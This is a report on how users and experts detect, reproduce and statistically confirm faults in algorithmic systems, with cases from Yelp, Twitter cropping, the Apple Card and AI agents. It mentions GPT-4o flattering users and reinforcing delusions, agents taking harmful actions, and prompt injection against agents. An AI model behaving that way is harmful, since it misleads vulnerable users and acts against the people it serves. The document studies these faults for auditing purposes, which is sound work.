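*User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019) analysed 458 posts by 242 people on Yelp's forums and interviews with 15 other Yelp users. The most popular theory, which 66 people proposed, was that Yelp's review filter favoured reviewers who were active on the site. Others blamed extreme ratings or a lack of detail for hidden reviews. Users tested these theories on their own reviews and kept finding exceptions. One person added photographs of the meal, and the filter hid the review anyway. Users also disagreed about whether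 Yelp should have a filter, with 33 people objecting to it and 32 defending it, mostly as protection against fake reviews.

The dispute became famous partly because of a number that several scholars have got wrong. Shen and colleagues and the legal researcher Palmiotto write that the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits. The number comes from MuckRock's *Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp*, which describes complaints people sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over four years. Eslami and colleagues cite the MuckRock article for both "nearly 700" FTC reports and "almost 700" lawsuits, which may be how the error spread. Law360's *Bad Yelp Reviews Set Off 2K FTC Complaints Since '08* reports that the FTC received more than 2,000 complaints about Yelp between 2008 and April 2014.

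Anyone can send the FTC a complaint without proving anything, but a lawsuit has to allege facts that would amount to a breach of the law. In *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a class action by small business owners. It held that manipulating reviews, if Yelp had done so, was not a wrongful use of economic fear, and that the owners had not alleged enough facts to support their separate claim that Yelp wrote negative reviews itself. Shen and colleagues say the case failed for lack of scientific evidence, but the court never decided whether Yelp had manipulated the reviews.

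In January 2015 Yelp announced that the FTC had closed a nearly year-long inquiry into its practices without taking action, according to Engadget's *Yelp* (2015). This makes the owners' accusation less likely to be true but doesn't disprove it.

The owners' main evidence was the timing, and coincidence could explain some of that. Suppose Yelp calls 10,000 businesses in a month, all of them decline to buy advertising, and in any given week the filter hides a good review from 5% of businesses. About 500 owners would then lose a good review in the week after their call, even if the calls had no effect on the filter. Those owners would be the most likely to complain. Ruling out coincidence would require comparing businesses that declined with businesses that bought advertising or never received a call, and the owners didn't have that data.

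Booking.com users who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything expected an overall score of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. This would happen if the site counted the lowest mark for each item as 2.5, making 2.5 the lowest possible average. Anyone could confirm the problem by filling in the form.

Booking.com had no forum, so guests used their hotel reviews to warn other people about its scores. *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2017) studied 162 guests who had independently discovered that the scores were biased, and found that they also tried to work out the algorithm and correct its effect. The study also compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three sites, and found that Booking.com's scores for low- and medium-quality hotels were up to 37% higher than those elsewhere. Booking.com later lowered its minimum score to 1 and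 let guests choose the overall score. Shen and colleagues think the users' complaints probably contributed to this, but offer no direct evidence.

Yelp's users attracted wide publicity without proving bias, while Booking.com's users attracted very little even though they were right. This difference is probably due in part to the forum and to the business owners having their livelihoods at stake. But the forum couldn't have settled the Yelp dispute, because testing the claim required comparing groups of businesses, and only Yelp had the records. At Booking.com, a single completed form was enough to show the fault.

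### Missing denominators and unequal reporting

Two thousand complaints about Yelp can't show how often its filter hides genuine reviews, because they don't include how many genuine reviews it handled or how many people were wronged but never complained. The 15 cases that Shen and colleagues collected have the same limitation, since they leave out harms that users didn't notice.

Counts of reports are an unreliable way to compare problems because some people are more likely to report than others. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes reviewers' tendency to give feedback only when they are extremely satisfied or dissatisfied. A mild fault that affects millions of people may therefore produce fewer reports than an infuriating one that affects thousands.

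Some groups are also more willing to take part than others. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their recruitment form but still had half as many men as women. No volunteer described themselves as very conservative. The researchers suspect the subject of bias seemed more relevant to people from marginalised groups.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-Reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) estimated how quickly city residents report problems such as fallen trees. It used more than 100,000 reports from New York and 900,000 from Chicago, and inferred the speed from how often several residents reported the same problem. The speed varied substantially between neighbourhoods and with residents' social and economic circumstances. Reporting of AI faults could be even more uneven, because a whole street can see a fallen tree but often only one person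 sees a chatbot's answer.

If a fault harms equal numbers of people in two groups, but one group is four times as likely to report it, that group will send four times as many reports. A company that fixes whatever gets the most reports will then neglect the group that reports less.

Social media makes the imbalance worse. In 2019 a researcher pointed out that Twitter had cropped out the heads of two women but not those of two men in the same picture, and few people joined in. The complaint about race in 2020 concerned the same algorithm and drew thousands of people, although both discussions were started by people with similarly large followings. Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference, including the prominence of the Black Lives Matter movement in 2020, but leave the question open.

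### Wrong theories and false reports

Users may see a real fault but misjudge its cause, even when they know some of the system's rules. In a German lawsuit brought by a gym owner, which Yelp won in 2020, the company disclosed some of its filtering criteria but not their relative weights. By one criterion, Yelp would probably hide a five-star review from someone with no friends on the site and no other reviews. Palmiotto posted such a review, and Yelp displayed it on the first page of results. One test can't refute a probabilistic rule, but it shows how little an outsider can predict from a partial list of criteria.

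People can also invent evidence. Consumerist's *Yelp's Controversial Business Tactics Contribute To 2,000 Complaints Received by FTC* (2014) describes an earlier investigation by New York's attorney general that found 19 companies faking positive Yelp reviews. A company could similarly organise false complaints about a rival's chatbot, and screenshots are easy to edit. None of the studies above measured how often this happens in user-driven audits, so the size of the risk is unclear. Yelp says it keeps the filter secret to prevent manipulation, which is a fair reason, but the secrecy also makes it harder for honest users to investigate.

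### Unpaid work and invisible harms

DeVos and colleagues paid participants up to $75 each, but people who investigate a system on their own usually earn nothing, and the work can be unpleasant. One participant who wanted a picture of a beautiful woman searched only for "women", because she feared that the full phrase would bring up mostly white women and swimsuit models. Another was tired of seeing straight weddings, so she searched for "lesbian wedding" from the start. This is a sensible way to avoid upsetting results, but it means that the people best able to recognise a fault may also be the least likely to see and document it.

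Many people give up on reporting because they see no response. One participant said that their reports to Facebook and Instagram had achieved nothing. If users stop reporting, complaints fall, and a company could mistake the drop for an improvement.

Some harms are invisible to the person they affect. When Yelp hides a review, its author still sees it among the recommended reviews while logged in, and has to log out or use another account to discover that it is hidden. Eslami and colleagues built a tool that highlighted people's hidden reviews, and nine of their 15 interviewees had at least one. The researchers had contacted 134 Yelp users to recruit interviewees, but Yelp treated the messages as promotional and asked the researchers to stop.

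The Apple Card complaint likewise depended on a comparison that most customers couldn't make. Hansson could compare his credit limit with his wife's, and he knew they shared their finances. A single woman with an unfairly low limit would have seen only her own. Asking her to report discrimination wouldn't help unless someone collected other customers' limits to compare with hers.

### Flattery and delusions

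The 2025 complaints about GPT-4o's flattery helped persuade OpenAI to start withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. Reports that ChatGPT was reinforcing people's delusions took much longer to have an effect. In early May 2025, Rolling Stone published interviews with people whose partners or relatives had come to believe, after long conversations with the chatbot, that they were spiritually chosen or had brought it to life. OpenAI acknowledged in August that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In October it said it had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress with the help of more than 170 mental health experts.

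Outside pressure continued in December 2025, when dozens of US state attorneys general asked OpenAI and other companies to allow independent audits for sycophantic and delusional outputs. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said it did so because few people still used the model.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI could undo the April update by restoring the previous version, while the delusions had no simple remedy. But evidence of the delusions was also much harder to gather. Anyone could check for flattery with a single prompt, but a delusion grew out of private conversations that relatives often couldn't see, and the person having it was unlikely to report a problem.

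The families also couldn't know how many others were in the same position. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be roughly 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed, since many may have been ill already. But no outside group could have produced even this figure, because only OpenAI had the conversations.

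Users also pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who were fond of the old model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. These protesters were easy to hear, but the people GPT-4o may have harmed were fewer and often didn't think anything was wrong.

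## How can experts test what a user reports?

A user's report usually describes a single event. To turn it into a finding, an investigator has to reproduce the event, work out what triggers it and measure how often it occurs.

### From report to finding

The full procedure has eight steps, though investigators often have to go back to an earlier one.

1. Record what the user entered, what the system returned, the date, the version and the context, such as earlier messages and account settings.
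2. Reproduce the behaviour, if possible on the same version and in the same context.
3. State a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong. "The tool crops out darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people" is testable, while "the tool is unfair" is too vague.
4. Change one factor at a time and hold everything else constant.
5. Test enough cases to tell a pattern from chance.
6. Estimate how often the fault occurs in real use and how badly it affects people. A fault that appears in half of an investigator's tests may still be rare if few users ever create those conditions.
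7. Fix the cause and repeat the tests.
8. Keep the case as a permanent test for later versions, along with some variations on it, because a company can correct the reported example and leave the wider fault in place.

Reports often lack the details that the first step requires. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, which determines the applicable law. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. A report that names only "Claude" could refer to any of several models, in different modes, on Anthropic's website, through its API or inside another company's product. How the user reached the model matters because the Claude Code faults,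 for example, didn't affect the API.

Longer forms give investigators more information but discourage people from reporting. One of the 12 forms has 53 fields and another has seven. Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required fields and further questions that depend on the earlier answers. They developed it with 49 experts, including security researchers who used it to report real flaws they had found. Ordinary users may find even this form difficult, since few know which version of a model they are using. A report button inside the product could record the version and settings automatically.

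### Twitter's image cropping

From 2018, Twitter used an algorithm to choose which part of a photo to show as a preview. A model trained on eye-tracking data gave each point in the photo a "saliency" score, which predicted how likely people were to look there. The algorithm then cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted a wide screenshot of a Zoom call with himself on one side and a Black colleague on the other. The preview showed only Madland, even after he swapped the two sides and tweeted the picture again. Another user placed the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, so that the preview could show only one of them. It showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, a user swapped the colours of the two men's ties, and the preview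 still showed McConnell. Shen and colleagues record further tests with different backgrounds, contrast levels and numbers of people, and with cartoon characters and dogs.

The swaps were good single-factor tests. They made position and tie colour unlikely explanations for those pictures, but they couldn't establish a general pattern. The algorithm always cropped the same picture in the same way, so a thousand reposts of McConnell and Obama added no evidence beyond the first post. One user, Vinay Prabhu, tried to solve this by running 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs. On a plain white background, the algorithm chose Black faces more often than white ones.

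Twitter first replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias but that it had "more analysis to do", according to NPR's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). Twitter described that testing in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Staff had combined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white with Black, white with Indian, white with Asian, and male with female. Twitter acknowledged that it should have published the method when it released the algorithm.

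Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), then ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They used photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, an open database that also lists the celebrities' gender and ethnicity. They sorted the photographs into four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men) and compared every pair of groups. For each pair, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one the algorithm favoured, repeating this 10,000 times.

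They measured fairness by "demographic parity", which here means that the algorithm favours each group about equally often. By their definition, the algorithm has a disparate impact on group *a*, compared with group *b*, if

P(chosen | *a*) / P(chosen | *b*) ≤ 1 − ε

where ε is the tolerated difference. The table gives the rounded results from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), with the ratio calculated from them.

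| Comparison | Favoured group | Share of pairs in which it was favoured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% | 0.72 |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% | 0.85 |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% | 0.75 |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% | 0.92 |

Users were therefore right that the algorithm favoured white people, at least in these photographs. But the overall difference was much smaller than the most famous examples suggested, since the algorithm still chose the Black person in 46% of pairs. Users had also posted examples of the algorithm choosing men over women, but the study found that it clearly favoured women.

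The size of Twitter's earlier test could explain why it missed the racial difference. With 200 trials, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so a true rate of 54% would produce a statistically significant result only about one time in five. With 10,000 trials, the margin is about 1 point. (This assumes that the photographs in the two tests were similar, which Twitter's post doesn't make clear.)

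Yee and colleagues also varied the method. Scaling all the photographs to the same height made little difference. But scoring each photograph separately, instead of joining the pair, reversed the preference for white men over Black men and shrank the preference for white women over Black women. The preference for women over men remained. The racial difference depended partly on what else was in the picture. One possible explanation is that most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out more. This would also fit Prabhu's opposite result on a white background, but Yee and colleagues call the explanation speculative. They didn't test whether the eye-tracking data used to train the model contributed to the difference.

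Always choosing the highest-scoring point also made small differences in score matter more. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.50, the algorithm shows the first every time, no matter who posts the picture.

### The 2019 complaint about women's bodies

The 2019 complaint about gender concerned a picture tweeted by VentureBeat, a technology news site. The preview cut off the two women's heads and centred on their chests. Hardly anyone ran further tests until the complaint about race revived interest in September 2020.

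Yee and colleagues examined what appears to be the same picture, a set of portraits of four AI researchers. The top and bottom halves had almost the same saliency scores, and choosing the point with the second-highest score would have moved the crop from the bottom half to the top. To look for a wider pattern, they selected tall pictures with more than one salient area, 100 of men and 100 of women. No more than three in each group had a crop centred away from the head, usually on something like a sports shirt number or a badge.

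This is evidence against a strong general tendency to focus on women's bodies, but the sample was small. If three failures occur in 100 photographs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. Celebrity portraits may also differ from the photographs people usually post. Yee and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

### What the measurements could not settle

Demographic parity doesn't determine how large a difference is acceptable. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's may indicate discrimination. By that standard, the overall racial difference in cropping would pass, with a ratio of 0.85, but the difference between white and Black women would fail, with a ratio of 0.75. The rule is for hiring and doesn't apply to photographs, but there is no obvious threshold to use instead.

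The meaning of a crop also depends on the picture. Yee and colleagues compare a photograph of two software engineers with one of two criminals, in which the person cropped out may be better off. Cropping a woman's photograph to her chest can be demeaning even if the algorithm was responding to the number on her shirt. An algorithm that chose at random whom to keep would achieve perfect parity but would still crop some people out of pictures they had posted themselves.

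The study was also limited by its use of Wikidata, which mainly covers celebrities from the United States and other Western countries and whose racial categories are only a rough guide to skin tone. The narrow margin of error accounts for uncertainty from randomly pairing these photographs, but not for how well they represent pictures on Twitter.

Twitter promised in October 2020, before the study was complete, to rely less on automatic cropping. It began testing full-size previews in March 2021 and released them to everyone in May. It published the study later that month and concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". It also released the code, which it used for its bias bounty later that year. The measurements helped explain the fault, but Twitter didn't need an exact rate to decide that people should control their own pictures.

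### The Apple Card

A formal investigation can also fail to confirm what users suspect. David Heinemeier Hansson, who started the complaints about the Apple Card, said that his wife had a better credit score than he did but a far lower limit. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a limit 10 times his wife's. But Fortune (2019) reported that one of its journalists had a $20,000 limit while her husband, whose credit score was virtually identical, had a $7,500 limit. A few couples' credit limits can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires data on many applicants.

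The New York State Department of Financial Services obtained that data. It reviewed lending decisions for nearly 400,000 New York residents, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). The department found that women and men with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes, according to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). It also examined the individual complaints, and in each one Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, could identify the reasons for its decision, such as income, debt or missed payments.

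*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that the department used regression analysis. This method can compare women and men while holding legitimate factors such as income and debt constant. It can test whether the bank treated similar applicants differently, but it can hide inequality in those factors. Suppose a woman has a short credit history because the family's accounts were always in her husband's name. Comparing her with men who have equally short histories would not reveal her low credit limit as discrimination. The department warned that the data used to build credit models can perpetuate unintended bias.

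Outsiders can't check the analysis. In 2022 a researcher who worked with Li and colleagues asked for the applicants' data, and the department refused. It cited the applicants' privacy, the confidentiality of bank investigations and harm to Goldman's competitive position. Removing names and birth dates would have addressed some of the privacy concern, but not the other two objections.

The complaint still revealed real problems. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) reports that Hansson and his wife could not get a clear reason for the decision and heard explanations such as "it's just the algorithm". The bank was able to explain its decisions to the regulator, but customers weren't getting those explanations. Banking Dive reported that the department criticised customer service and a perceived lack of transparency. During the investigation, Apple and Goldman changed a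 rule that had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

The department also identified a common misunderstanding that people who use a spouse's credit account have the same credit profile as the spouse. A couple who believe this could see discrimination in a difference that their separate credit records explain. An investigation that doesn't confirm a user's theory can still reveal a confusing rule, a missing explanation or a question that the law doesn't cover.

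### Users who became auditors

Hansson depended on a regulator to test his suspicion, but some people who notice a fault have the skills to investigate it themselves. Latanya Sweeney's study of arrest-record advertisements began when she searched for her own name. Safiya Noble, a professor of information studies, searched Google for "black girls" while looking for an activity for her stepdaughter and nieces, and the results were mostly pornography. She went on to study racism in search engines. One of the researchers who compared Booking.com's hotel scores with those on other sites first noticed the problem as a customer.

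Software had failed to detect Joy Buolamwini's face, but her formal study instead measured how accurately commercial products identified people's gender. The products were significantly less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A personal experience can thus point to a kind of system and a group of people worth testing, even if the formal study doesn't reproduce the original event.

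Sweeney, Noble and Buolamwini were already researchers with the training to turn an experience into a study, so these cases don't show that most users could do the same.

### Why one rerun of a chatbot is not enough

Anyone who posted Madland's picture would have got the same crop, but a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually chooses words partly at random. If an investigator enters the reported prompt once and gets a harmless answer, that is little evidence against the report.

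If a harmful answer appears with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent reruns all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 5% failure rate and 20 reruns, this is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the investigator needs

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

which gives 59 reruns when *p* is 5%.

| Chance of failure per run | Chance that 20 reruns all miss it | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it |
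|---|---|---|
| 33% | Under 0.1% | 8 |
| 18% | 2% | 16 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Measuring the failure rate takes many more runs than observing a single failure. Three failures in 59 runs would suggest a rate of about 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Estimating a 5% rate to within 1 percentage point would take about 1,800 runs.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examined 152 cases in which a computer-operating AI agent running on Claude 4.5 Haiku had behaved harmfully. The researchers repeated each case five times and used another model to judge the results. The harm recurred in 57.6% of runs and at least once in 87.5% of cases.

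In five attempts, 19 of the 152 cases never recurred. If every case had the same 57.6% chance of recurring on each attempt, about 99% of them would have recurred at least once. Some cases must therefore be much less repeatable than others, so the average rate is a poor guide to how many reruns a particular report needs. The 19 cases may include real but infrequent faults, since a fault that appears in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in five reruns.

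### Chat history, memory and updates

These calculations assume that every rerun happens under the conditions that produced the original answer. Reproducing those conditions can be harder than running the test many times.

A screenshot of the last exchange leaves out the earlier messages and any saved memories, both of which can affect the answer. An investigator can also vary this context by running the prompt alone, then with the full conversation, then with the user's saved memories as well. If the fault appears only with the memories, the investigator can remove them one at a time to look for the cause. These tests may still not explain the fault, because a product can retrieve information or add instructions that the user never sees.

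Experts may also fail to reproduce a problem because the system has changed since the user reported it. Someone who received a complaint about GPT-4o's flattery on 27 April 2025 and started testing on 30 April would have been testing the previous model, because OpenAI had withdrawn the update in between. The investigator might have wrongly concluded that the user was mistaken. Companies can also change a chatbot's instructions or search tools without changing the model's name, so the name and date may not identify exactly which system the user saw.

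Chien and colleagues found a similar problem in their study of 15 US legal actions over algorithmic discrimination. They call for better methods of reconstructing old versions of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs. Usually only the operator has these records. To let outsiders verify complaints, a company could keep old versions available for testing for a while, or at least give each answer an identifier that the company can match to the exact configuration that produced it.

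### Privacy

The context an investigator needs may be what the user least wants to share. Someone reporting that a chatbot encouraged a delusion might have to hand over weeks of conversations about their health, marriage and beliefs. The conversations may also contain private information about relatives who never agreed to share it.

Removing names and other identifying details helps protect the user's privacy, but it can also remove whatever caused the fault. An investigator can instead replace the private details with invented ones and check whether the behaviour persists. If it does, the investigator can share the invented version with other testers. If it doesn't, the company may be able to rerun the original conversation on its own systems, with the user's permission. This protects privacy better than publishing the conversation, but outsiders have to trust the company's result.

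### Rebuilding incidents involving agents

AI agents make reproduction even harder. They can delete files, send messages or spend money, so an investigator can't safely repeat such an incident on real accounts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) introduces a method called ROGUE-AI that rebuilds reported incidents offline. For each one, the researchers also create a matched control that lacks only the suspected cause, the same principle as swapping McConnell's and Obama's ties.

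The researchers used a team of AI agents to find and check reports, build the replications and repair any that failed. Because these agents can make mistakes, each of their judgements was checked independently, and ordinary code determined whether harm occurred. This process produced 108 replications from 253 reports. In the replications, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

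That difference is strong evidence that the suspected cause matters in the rebuilt incident, but weaker evidence that it mattered in the original, because a replication based on media reports may leave out something important that nobody reported. A single rerun would also be misleading, because at a rate of 18% it would show nothing wrong 82% of the time.

For all five models tested in the replications, incidents with no attacker led to more harm than those involving prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. The cause was often ordinary, such as a hazard the agent had never seen. Changing one thing at the point where a session first went wrong prevented the harm in 118 of the 208 harmful sessions.

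Developers can rerun the replications on a new model for between $0.54 and $47, so it is practical to keep them as permanent tests. However, a few reruns can miss a remaining fault. If the old model failed 18% of the time, a new one with the same fault would have about a 37% chance of passing five runs in a row. The researchers have also released the replications publicly as a benchmark. Outsiders can use it to check a developer's results, but developers can also train their models on those particular incidents, so a convincing test of a fix would include new variations that the developer hasn't seen.

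## When do many individual reports show a pattern?

An expert can show that a fault exists by reproducing a single user's report. Showing that a system harms one group more often than others takes many reports and something to compare them with. Suppose one group sends a fifth of all complaints about a mortgage lender. That share is not unusual if the group also makes up a fifth of applicants. If it makes up only a tenth, the lender may be treating the group worse, or people in the group may just complain more readily. A statistical test can show that the extra complaints are unlikely to be chance, but inferring harm from them requires an assumption about how likely each group is to report problems.

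### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues use the term aggregated individual reporting (AIR) for a scheme in which people affected by one identified system report specific experiences with it. The scheme's administrator combines the reports over time to evaluate how the system behaves, and acts on certain results, for example by withdrawing an update or opening an investigation. The people affected can include non-users, such as a ChatGPT user's relatives or the patients of a doctor who uses AI to write notes.

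The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Customers get answers, and academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

Some reports don't need to be aggregated, because a single confirmed case of the problem is reason enough to act. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes feedback on Hyperscribe, an AI tool that writes notes on medical appointments. Between September and December 2025, clinicians sent more than 100 comments, and the project team linked each one to an internal investigation. One of the problems under investigation, the contamination of one patient's data with another's, is of this kind.

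Aggregating reports can help establish harms that no single report can. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, collected reports from YouTube users through a browser extension called RegretsReporter. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for videos people regretted seeing, and that non-English speakers were worst affected. FairFare, a tool that pools ride-hailing drivers' pay data, helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. Both projects were narrower than a full AIR scheme because they measured only what their organisers had chosen beforehand. In June 2026 Dai and colleagues knew of no public AIR scheme for an AI system in mainstream use.

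### Why a list of incidents is not enough

Public incident databases resemble AIR but mostly collect news stories about any AI system. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns the New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The harm was the decision to use the software, and the entry has little information about how often the software fails. As with the complaints about Yelp, counting such entries can't produce a failure rate for any one product.

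Even incident counts are unreliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the OECD's AI incident monitor processes news in four-day windows, so an event that stays in the news for months can become several entries. The AI Incident Database sometimes groups several related events under one title.

The patterns in a set of reports also depend on what gets disclosed. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) analysed 336 records of failures by AI agents and found that the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and in how autonomously the agents acted. The registry is still useful for deciding what to test, which is the use the paper recommends.

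Judging incidents one at a time can also hide their combined scale. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together would rate 4 or 5.

### The vaccine reporting system as a model

Dai and colleagues' main working example of AIR is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), runs it with the national public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Manufacturers and health professionals must report certain problems that follow vaccination, and patients may report them too. The agencies look for problems that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine and then investigate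 them.

VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the problem, as *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* explains. People fall ill for many reasons in the weeks after a vaccination, so one report is weak evidence. Analysts therefore use "disproportionality" measures, which typically check whether a problem makes up a larger share of the reports about one vaccine than of the reports about others. According to *A signal detection method for temporal variation of adverse effect*, a high figure is a signal whose cause needs further investigation.

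*Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* lists familiar weaknesses of the system: under-reporting, incomplete reports and surges in reporting when the public is paying attention, as during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. The BMJ found that the public database contains only initial reports, while the agencies keep updates and corrections on a separate system. Outsiders who repeat an official analysis may therefore count cases that officials have since corrected.

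VAERS has advantages that a reporting scheme for chatbots would lack. Vaccination is a distinct event with a date, and health agencies know roughly how many people of each age and sex have been vaccinated.

### Comparing a group's reports with its share of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-step test for finding groups that a system harms disproportionately.

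1. Name the harm and list the groups to compare. Groups can overlap, so one person can count as a woman, as someone over 65 and as a woman over 65.
2. Find each group's share of the system's users, *u*.
3. Choose a threshold, β, for how over-represented a group must be among the reports before the administrator acts.
4. As each report arrives, test whether the group's underlying share of reports, *s*, is greater than β × *u*.
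5. Flag any group that passes the test, and investigate.

Passing the test shows only that the group is over-represented among the reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, let *R* mean that a person reports, *Y* that the system harms them, and *G* that they belong to the group. By Bayes' rule,

*s* / *u* = P(*G* | *R*) / P(*G*) = P(*R* | *G*) / P(*R*)

The report-to-incidence ratio is the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. It is ρ = P(*R*) / P(*Y*) for the whole population and ρ_G = P(*R* | *G*) / P(*Y* | *G*) for the group. The group's relative risk is RR = P(*Y* | *G*) / P(*Y*). Substituting these into the first equation gives

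*s* / *u* = (ρ_G / ρ) × RR

A group's over-representation among reports is thus its extra reporting multiplied by its extra harm. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, and the test has shown that *s* / *u* is at least β, then

RR ≥ β / *b*

For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of users, the test shows that its share of reports is at least 20%, and *b* is 1.25. Then β is 2, and the relative risk is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6.

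In whole numbers, the same example is a system with 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 belong to the group. The system harms 5,000 people and receives 1,000 reports, or one for every five people harmed. The group sends 200 of those reports. If its members send at most 1.25 times the average number of reports per person harmed, they send at most one for every four, so at least 800 of them were harmed. That is at least 8% of the group, or 1.6 times the 5% rate among all users. Because the 5% includes the group itself, the group's rate is slightly more than that compared with everyone else's, at least about 1.7 times.

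The result can also support a claim about how common the harm is within the group, but this requires assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed people report. If unharmed members report at no more than β times the average rate for the whole population, and the group's share of reports is above β × *u*, then at least some members suffered the harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues use this version for vaccines.

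### Why frequent checking causes false alarms

A small excess of reports from one group can easily be due to chance. If a group makes up 10% of users and 10% of reporters, there is about a 26% chance that it will send at least two of the first ten reports. An ordinary significance test sets a limit that chance alone will rarely exceed, say 5% of the time, if the analyst checks only once.

But an administrator who wants early warning will check after every report, and each check is another chance for a false alarm. The group's share of reports drifts up and down at random, and the administrator stops as soon as it crosses the limit. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to almost 20%. If the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is certain.

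Vaccine regulators face the same problem. The European Medicines Agency's catalogue entry for an ongoing study, *Bayesian Evaluation of Time-To-Event and Reliability* (2022), identifies the FDA's standard method as MaxSPRT, which tests data as they accumulate but needs a schedule of checks set beforehand. Dai, Gradu and colleagues adapt two tests that allow a check after every report, with no fixed end date. Both tests keep the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group at or below a chosen level, α.

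The sequential Z-test counts the group's reports and flags the group when the count is far enough above the number expected at the limit. After *n* reports, with |*G*| groups under test, the count must reach

*n*β*u* + ½ √(2.07 *n* ln(|*G*| (2 + log₂ *n*)² / α))

The first term is the number of reports expected if the group's share is exactly β × *u*. The second is a safety margin large enough to cover every past and future check. The margin grows more slowly than the number of reports, so the share needed for a flag falls towards β × *u*. The table shows this for a group that makes up 10% of users, with β = 2, 29 groups and α = 0.1.

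| Total reports | Reports needed from the group | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 275 | 27.5% |
| 10,000 | 2,240 | 22.4% |

This version, called the finite-sample Z-test, has a guarantee that holds for any number of reports. A faster version replaces the ½ with √(β*u*(1 − β*u*)), which is usually smaller. Its guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it holds approximately when there are many reports, so this version flags no one until a minimum number have arrived.

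The betting-style test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above the limit. Before each report arrives, the test chooses a stake, λ, between 0 and 1. A report from the group increases the gambler's money, and any other report reduces it. The test records the natural logarithm of the money, ω, which starts at zero and changes with each report:

ω_t = ω_(t−1) + ln(1 + λ_t(*x*_t − β*u*))

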